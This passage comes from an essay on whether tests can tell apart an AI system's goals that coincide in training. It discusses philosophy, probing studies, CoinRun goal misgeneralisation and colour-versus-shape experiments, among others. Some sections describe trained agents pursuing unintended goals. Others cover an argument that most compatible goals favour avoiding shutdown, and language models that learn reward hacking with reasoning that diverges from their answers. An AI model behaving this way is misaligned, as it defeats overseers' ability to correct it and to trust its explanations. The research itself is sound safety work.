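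History also can't make two devices behave differently if they are now physically identical. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact duplicate of himself that forms by accident from colliding particles. According to theories that derive mental content from a history of selection, Swampman has no beliefs or desires, although none of Davidson's friends could tell the two apart. Many philosophers find this absurd. Defenders reply that if an accidental duplicate of a car had a fuel gauge that didn't move, the gauge would not be broken, because nobody designed it to measure anything. Either way, Swampman and Davidson would respond alike to any new situation. A system's history therefore helps an observer predict it only as evidence of how it works now.

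### Looking inside

Access to a system's inner workings makes new interventions possible. Suppose a thermostat's controller chooses its setting by adding 20 to an internal estimate of the sensor's error. The sensor has always been perfect, so the estimate has always been zero and the setting has always been 20. From outside, the controller looks the same as one that has no estimate and always uses 20. An engineer who opens it can change the estimate to 5 and watch the setting rise to 25, as the room goal requires, without putting a lamp near the sensor.

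The engineer learned something about the controller's goal, but only by carrying out a separating intervention. The engineer could always have separated the two goals, even though people who couldn't open the controller could not. If the controller contains only the number 20, there is no estimate to change. Inspecting the number won't show whether it stands for the room's temperature or the reading, because it has always matched both.

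Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals inside a system at all. They trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. Both tasks involved telling apart points from two clouds of data, but each task used a different pair of clouds. They then gave the networks' raw weights to a probe, a second classifier that had to work out which task each network had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that so many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable from inside, though they acknowledge that the probes' limitations may be to blame.

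A probe could fail even if the weights contain the answer. Suppose a network multiplies its input, x, by one weight and then by another.

| First weight | Second weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6x |
| −2 | −3 | 6x |
| 2 | −3 | −6x |
| −2 | 3 | −6x |

No linear probe can separate the two networks that compute 6x from the two that compute −6x, because no weighted sum of a network's two weights is higher for both of the first pair than for both of the second. The product of the weights does separate them. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply the weights, but it might not learn this with many weights and only 1,000 examples.

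The two tasks in the experiment were also separable, since anyone could have run the networks on data from both and seen which they did better. The experiment therefore shows that one way of reading weights can miss a difference that exists. It provides little evidence about methods that record a network's computations as it runs, or that change those computations and observe the effect. But the probes failed on very simple networks, which is a reason not to assume that a goal will be easy to find in a large system.

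### Finding and editing goals in trained agents

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations, or internal values, of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that had to find its way to a marked square on a grid. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from these values. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, a non-linear probe correctly identified the contents of 75.7 per cent of squares, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. On average, the non-linear probe placed the marked square less than two steps from its true position, even on the largest grids.

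The reconstructed grids help tell a system's goal from its beliefs, as with the helmsman who didn't know about the hidden iron. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent would have been right on the probe's reconstructed grid. Many of the model's errors may therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a different goal. Some of these moves will match by chance, because in an open grid two of the four moves often lead towards the target.

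Finding where the model represents the marked square doesn't show that the model is trying to reach the square, because a system trying to avoid it would need the same information. Arghal and colleagues therefore also replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the target or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its answer. Replacing every layer's record of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so the result doesn't isolate a goal. Adding a useless key to the grid was more informative. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and in 67.3 per cent when the key was on one of two equally short routes. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

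Researchers have had more success steering smaller agents. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies agents that learn to reach a given target state. Each agent represents every state as a list of numbers and heads for states whose lists resemble the target's. When the researchers gave a patch of the environment the target's list, agents often detoured into it, even on runs where they also reached the real target. When the researchers gave every state in one room the negative of the target's list, agents went around the room.

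These edits separate "reach the target" from "reach whatever has the target's internal representation", two goals that coincide as long as the representations are accurate. But an agent that wanted the real target would also make the detour if it mistook the patch for the target, so the edit may have planted a false belief. To tell which goal the agents had, the researchers would need agents that could discover the edit and correct for it.

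Editing a network can also mislead in ways that moving a coin can't. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of edit push a network into internal states it doesn't normally enter. These states can activate hidden circuits, which may produce the behaviour the researchers expected through a mechanism unrelated to how the network usually works. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's inner workings needs evidence against other internal explanations that would pass the same tests but fail elsewhere. The original problem therefore recurs inside the network. A unit that is active whenever the room is warm is also active whenever the reading is high, and its activity alone doesn't show which of the two the controller uses it to track.

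### Lewis and natural goals

If history and inner workings can't decide between two goals, we might choose the more natural one. David Lewis gives the best-known argument for this in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). An interpretation of somebody's beliefs and desires should fit what they do, given their evidence, but Lewis argues that fit alone leaves far too many interpretations. Suppose a person has the same evidence and does the same things in two possible worlds, but in one of them everything the person never observes is horrible. If we swap how likely and how desirable we take the person to find these worlds, the new interpretation fits as well as the old one. We could therefore interpret decent people as wanting everything out of their sight to be horrible.

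Lewis's solution is to interpret people as having reasonable attitudes, which are about fairly natural properties unless something shows otherwise. We should say that somebody wants a long life, not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. Lewis also discusses "quaddition", which is the same as addition for small numbers but gives 5 if any of the numbers is above a certain limit. He writes that addition "can win by default", so people intend to quadd only if they say or think something that fits quaddition better.

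By the same reasoning, the program that has always gone to the coin has the coin goal, not the coxit goal. Lewis holds that the preference for natural properties is part of what it is for a state to have content at all, not a discovery about human psychology or a hopeful guess. If he is right about this, and right that naturalness doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary, there is a fact about which goal the program has, and nobody needs to build an impossibly large level to establish it.

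However, we can't predict from this fact what the program would do in such a level. Lewis points out that a person given very large numbers may neither add nor quadd, but put the homework aside and complain that it is too hard. The person still intended to add. Similarly, we could correctly attribute the coin goal to a program that would wander aimlessly in a huge level, so we can't learn from the attribution whether the program would reach the coin there.

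Naturalness also comes in degrees, so one might argue that a room's temperature is more natural than a thermometer's reading, which can be a needle's position, a voltage or a number on a screen. But Lewis allows other considerations to outweigh naturalness, and a small difference in naturalness seems a poor reason to be confident that a device isn't pursuing its reading. Philosophers also disagree about the theory itself. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues against the usual interpretation of the role Lewis gave naturalness, and *No Work For a Theory of Universals* tries to rebuild his accounts of reference and other things without perfectly natural properties.

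### Short descriptions

Computer scientists often measure simplicity by description length. They choose a language, write each hypothesis in it as briefly as possible, and give a hypothesis that takes L bits a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L). Suppose "reach the coin" takes 10 bits and the coxit goal takes 40, because it has to mention the coin, the exit and the size limit. The coin goal then starts with odds of 2³⁰ to 1, or about a billion to one, over the coxit goal. Both goals predict the same behaviour in every reachable level, so the odds never change.

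The billion comes entirely from the language. A language with a short word for the coxit and none for the coin could reverse the two lengths, and with them the odds, as with "green" and "grue". The standard defence of description length is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. If two languages can each express any computation, the shortest descriptions in one are longer than those in the other by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. If each new observation favoured the coin goal by 2 to 1, 60 observations would turn odds of a billion to one against it into odds of a billion to one in its favour. But no observation favours one inseparable goal over the other, so the effect of the language never fades.

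If we use a description-length prior, we therefore stipulate the answer unless we have a reason to choose one language over another. We have such a reason when we want to predict what a particular learner will acquire, because its inputs, structure and training method make some features easier to learn than others, and experiments can measure which ones.

### Colour or shape?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with more than 1,000 agents. They followed up an experiment in which Lauro Langosco and others had trained an agent to find a goal in a maze. The goal was always a yellow line in training, so colour and shape were perfectly confounded. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went for the gem, which suggested it had learned to seek the colour.

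Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents in simplified mazes, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, as if they had learned the shape. This seems to result from how the agents receive images, which is as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is bright in both red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think agents that had learned to find the goal mainly through the green channel went for the green line, while those that used the red channel went for the gem. When they repeated the training on a black background, the agents were about evenly split between a red line and a green one. An agent's preference between these two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly agents preferred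 the yellow gem to the red line.

Asking whether the agents had learned colour or shape was therefore partly the wrong question. Yellow is a simple property in human language, but in these agents' inputs it is a combination of two channels, so "bright in the green channel" is a simpler feature. Which channel an agent relied on was arbitrary and could change with the seed. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line in a further test, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so even a reliable forecast of what most agents will learn may be wrong about a particular one.

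Brown and Young (2026) got a different result in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Each agent then chose between the two objects in every possible pair from a set of 24. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which Brown and Young attribute to the type of image-processing network they used. A general preference for simple goals doesn't specify whether colour or shape is simpler, so it would not have predicted both sets of results.

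Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. Training on an object raises its value towards a ceiling, and features the network picks up more easily get more of the increase. In the following made-up example, the ceiling is 10, all values start at 0, and shapes gain value four times as fast as colours.

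| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3.6 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 8 |

After the first stage, a red ring is already worth 2, so the second stage adds only 8 points, 1.6 to red and 6.4 to the ring. The cross keeps its value of 8. Given a black cross and a black ring, this agent would choose the cross about 83 per cent of the time, even though it had most recently trained on a ring. Brown and Young found the same patterns in their real agents. Values from the first stage persisted, a feature that both goals shared became stronger, and this shared feature reduced how much value the new feature gained.

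When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than which objects the agent trained on. All the agents had the same kind of network and moved through mazes, and Brown and Young trained only one for each sequence of goals.

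Language models can also learn from a correct but confounded reward. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) examines models trained on multiple-choice questions with a reward that is correct but correlated with the answer's position. The training made the models' written reasoning diverge from their answers, and it also changed their behaviour on kinds of data not used in training. Asking such a model to explain its choice would therefore be an unreliable way to find out whether it had learned to follow correctness or position.

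### Predicting a goal and justifying it

Even if Brown and Young's model correctly predicts that an agent trained on red crosses will prefer a black cross to a red ring, that doesn't make "find crosses" the correct goal. The training reward was the same for finding red things and for finding crosses, so only the developers' intentions could make one of the goals correct. If the developers wanted red things, the agent has learned the wrong goal. They may never have thought about black crosses, in which case neither goal is correct until they decide what they want.

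Predictions about inseparable goals also can't be checked. Brown and Young could check their model by putting a black cross and a red ring in the same maze, but no such check is possible for the coin and the coxit. Even if researchers trained programs on small levels and tested them on the largest ones available, the results would fit both goals equally well.

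## Does it matter which goal a system has if no test can tell?

Perhaps nobody needs to know whether a program has the coin goal or the coxit goal if nobody can find out. Suppose no one, including the program, will ever meet a level that separates the two. Then both goals have the same optimal policies in every level the program meets. An optimal program will choose from those policies whichever goal it has, and its choice will be optimal for both, so knowing the goal wouldn't help anyone predict a move or prevent a loss.

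This argument works for the coxit, which differs from the coin only in levels too large ever to build, so developers can ignore it without first deciding whether coins are more natural than coxits.

The argument assumes that the system acts optimally, because goals with the same optimal policies can still lead to different mistakes. For example, two controllers might both aim for 20 degrees, but one treats a cold room as ten times worse than an equally overheated one, while the other treats both errors alike. If each sometimes picks a wrong setting, but avoids the settings that are worst by its own goal, the first will leave the room cold less often. This problem doesn't arise when one goal is about a room's temperature and the other is about a perfect sensor's reading of it, because the two goals give every policy the same utility, including bad ones.

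The argument also requires that only actions and their results matter. Two shopkeepers may always give their customers the right change, one out of honesty and the other for fear of being caught. We can still think better of the honest one, even if the other will never get a chance to cheat unnoticed.

### Environments that the evaluator can't reach

The argument usually fails because something will eventually separate the goals. The argument requires that nobody ever encounters a separating environment, even by accident, but an evaluator who says that no test can tell the goals apart normally means only that no test available to the evaluator can. A tenant who can't open the thermostat's case can't put a lamp beside the sensor, but the afternoon sun may reach the sensor next summer. The system may also be able to do things its evaluators can't, like the agent that found paint in a grid only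 it could enter.

How much this matters depends on how likely the system is to meet such an environment and how much harm would follow. Suppose that in the ward of newborn babies there is a 1 per cent chance each year that other equipment will warm the sensor by 5 degrees. A controller with the room goal would correct for this, while one with the reading goal would not. If the evaluator considers the two goals equally likely, the ward has a 1 in 200 chance each year of being 5 degrees too cold, a risk that would hardly matter in a storeroom.

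### CoinRun

A well-known example of goals that coincided in training and then separated comes from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that start at the left of each level, avoid enemies and obstacles, and earn 10 points for reaching a coin. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" therefore required the same behaviour throughout training.

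When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. They still got past the enemies and obstacles, so they had kept their skills and were using them for something other than the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a loss of ability. The lemma of Friedl and colleagues allows for this kind of result when training doesn't separate two goals.

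Varying the coin's position during training changed what the agents pursued. When 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents ran past the coin much less often, and more variation reduced this further. Even agents that had only ever seen coins at the end of the level hit the coin more often than they would have hit an invisible one by accident, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

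Moving the coin didn't fully identify the goal, because an agent that runs to the end may be trying either to move right or to reach the wall. To separate these, the researchers made the end wall permeable. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and each time they went through it and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to those estimates. So the part that chooses actions had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

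These agents were simple networks that chose each move from a single image, and their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* has since reported a similar effect in language models that learned to pursue the answer's position when option A was always correct in training.

Brown and Young found that agents can have consistent preferences even where training left them open. They scored each object using an agent's choices in three-quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, although the agents had never faced such a choice in training. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings may therefore work steadily towards a goal that nobody has identified.

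### The training-compatible goal set

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set as every reward function under which the trained agent takes the best available action in every state visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes some functions that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end of the level.

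Two goals in this set can still be separable. A goal belongs to the set as long as the agent's actual actions are optimal under it, so two goals in the set may have different sets of optimal policies. The definition also covers only the states the agent visited in training.

Krakovna and Kramar reason that rearranging the rewards of unvisited states doesn't affect the training record, so the new reward function still belongs to the set. Strictly, this holds only if the agent couldn't have reached the unvisited states by acting differently in training. Otherwise, a large enough reward in one of those states would make its training behaviour suboptimal.

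They use this freedom to argue that most training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Suppose an agent can either shut down or go to one of three rooms and stay there. One of these outcomes has a reward of 5, the others have a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.5. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, but receives a room's reward at every step. If shutdown has the 5, the agent should shut down, because staying in a room is worth only 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If a room has the 5, the agent should go there. Three of the four possible arrangements therefore favour avoiding shutdown. In general, if there are n states that the agent can keep revisiting, and the discount factor is high enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

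This fraction is a probability only if training picks a goal at random from the set. Krakovna and Kramar make this simplifying assumption, and they also assume that the agent learns a goal at all and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Brown and Young's results are evidence against a random choice, because their agents' preferences depended predictably on which features were easiest to learn.

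### What decisions in one environment imply about another

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its decisions in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its internal causal model of the world. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the original environment. The observer has unlimited data from that environment, including the utility of each result on a scale from 0 to 1, but can't see the internal model.

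The agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision as suboptimal under every internal model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B and tries to make as many patients healthy as possible. Its owners then consider using it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40 per cent of patients were already at that level. B made all of these patients healthy and A made half healthy, a difference equal to 0.2 of all patients. The other 60 per cent never had that blood pressure, so the data don't show how either treatment would work once the drug had changed their blood pressure.

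| Patients | Share | Lowest advantage of B | Highest advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already at the drug's level | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Not at that level | 60% | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| All | 100% | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Bellot and colleagues state the result as two lower bounds, −0.4 for B's advantage over A and −0.8 for A's advantage over B. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the lower bound on the other's advantage were above zero. Both bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either. The paper gives two internal models that fit all the data and favour opposite treatments.

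Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability when an intervention fixes some variables at the values z. If the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z) · E_d[Y | z] + P_d*(z) · (1 − E_d*[Y | z]) > 1.

P_d(z) is the share of cases that had the values z anyway when the agent chose d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. For ruling out A, the left side is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is 0.4 too low. The full theorem adds terms for information the agent sees before deciding.

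If the decision doesn't affect how common z is, the condition can hold only when more than half of the original cases already had z. As z becomes rarer, the left side approaches zero and the data rule out less. For example, if nobody has ever warmed a thermostat's sensor, the data can't rule out any response to a lamp.

So far, the observer has known the agent's utility. Now suppose the medical system pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90 per cent of the cases that the measure counts as healthy. The lower bounds then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value. Theorem 3 shows that if an agent learns that some mechanism has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any of the agent's decisions, whatever the data.

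These bounds allow for every internal model that fits the data, so a real agent may be easier to predict if the observer knows how it learned. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds tighten if the agent is also grounded in environments where experimenters have fixed some of the same variables.

### Training on rare separating cases

Developers who can produce separating cases can include some in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how many an agent needs in three maze games. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. In the third, a mouse collects keys and earns rewards only for opening chests with them. Ordinary levels of this game have 3 keys and 10 chests. The separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that has learned to value keys will waste time collecting more than it can use.

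The researchers tested shares of separating levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent, as well as 0 and 100 per cent. With ordinary training, which draws levels at random, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner game and the key game until the share reached about 10 per cent. In the dish game, about 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

Training against an adversary that looks for levels with high regret needed fewer separating cases. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1 per cent of levels separated the goals, and some worked at lower shares. The most successful adversary made small edits to its levels and calculated the best possible score in each exactly. Systems trained against it were highly robust in all three games at every share tested above zero, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

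Developers will rarely have such a calculation. When the same adversary instead used the agent's best score so far on a level as its estimate, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game. Agents seldom score well by chance when chests are rare, so this estimate could be far too low, and the adversary could miss the levels where the agent had the most to learn.

None of these methods helps if no level separates the goals and nobody can generate one. Suppose that a share α of levels are separating, and that the adversary chooses each of them w times as often as an ordinary level. Their share of training is then

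αw / (αw + 1 − α).

If α is 0.001 and w is 1,000, about half the training levels will separate the goals. If α is zero, none will, whatever the value of w. The adversary also has nothing to look for, since an agent that takes the shortest route to the corner has no regret in any level where the cheese is there.

In such levels, a reward for reaching the cheese and a reward for first reaching the corner are identical at every step. Running the same training program with the same random seed would therefore produce the same agent with either reward. So no training method that uses only these levels and rewards can favour the cheese over the corner.

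Editing levels helps only if the edits can separate the goals. In the main experiments, the edits changed the walls and the mouse's starting position but never moved the cheese away from the corner, and the method failed when none of the original levels separated the goals. In a further experiment, the edits also moved the cheese to random positions, and the adversary found many levels that separated the goals even though the original set had none. The developers could therefore have separated the goals from the start by moving the cheese.

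Developers also need to know which behaviour to reward in the new cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward remains reliable there, but acknowledge that in practice it may not be. Similarly, someone who puts a lamp beside a thermostat's sensor needs a second thermometer to tell whether the room is still at 20 degrees. Training with an adversary also takes more computing, which is a smaller problem. In the two simpler games, it took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

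### Looking for a new test

If no known environment separates two goals, developers can look for a new one, as the CoinRun researchers did when they made the wall permeable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) provides a general method. It says that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome. An observer can therefore guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour.

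They apply this to CoinRun by considering what the agent does if somebody puts the coin directly in front of it. An agent trained only with coins at the end keeps running to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with varied coin positions stops heading for the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if observers can make enough interventions. To apply it to two inseparable goals, an observer would have to guarantee one outcome without the other, but any intervention that did so would separate the goals. The search for such an intervention may therefore be long and find nothing, and finding nothing doesn't prove that the goals are inseparable. Some tests, such as warming the sensor in the ward, would also be harmful.

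### Acting acceptably under both goals

Developers can also keep both candidates and look for actions that are acceptable under either. This resembles reporting a defining set when the data can't identify a single cause. Suppose it's unclear whether a controller's owner wants the room or the sensor reading at 20 degrees, and a lamp then warms the sensor by 5 degrees. A setting of 22.5 puts the reading at 22.5 and the room at 17.5, so each is 2.5 degrees from 20. That works if the owner can tolerate an error of 3 degrees, but if the limit is 2, no setting is acceptable under both goals.

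Sometimes the compromise requires little sacrifice. In a version of CoinRun that continued after the agent touched the coin, an agent could collect the coin and then run to the end, losing only a little time. People can also protect themselves without changing the system. The ward staff could install a second thermometer with an alarm to warn them of a cold room, whichever goal the controller had.

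However, a developer who hedges between candidate goals has to list them first, and the list can't include every goal that fits the evidence. For almost any action in an unfamiliar state, the training-compatible goal set contains some goal that makes that action a terrible choice. A developer who tried to satisfy the whole set would find no action acceptable, so hedging depends on a prior judgement about which goals are plausible.

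### Restricting the system

The remaining option is to keep the system in environments where the goals lead to the same behavior. If the restriction holds, it doesn't matter which goal the system has. But nobody can use the system elsewhere, and someone has to notice when conditions change.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied whether an agent could notice this itself and hand over control. They took a CoinRun agent trained with coins at the end of levels and ran it on 1,000 levels with coins elsewhere. When the agent asked for help, a second agent trained on the new kind of level chose the next move.

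Help improved the results, but agents that asked for it when they were unsure of their next move mostly asked at the far wall, after they had missed the coin. They rarely asked when they met the coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, and about as well as using software that detects unusual observations.

To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the new levels to decide when to ask for help. The controller that received the game's images asked at 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked at 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, usually near ledges. This suggests that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all, in which case the agent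 could not have detected that the coin had moved. The first controller could detect this because the researchers had trained it on levels with misplaced coins. Developers with goals that no test can separate would have no such levels.
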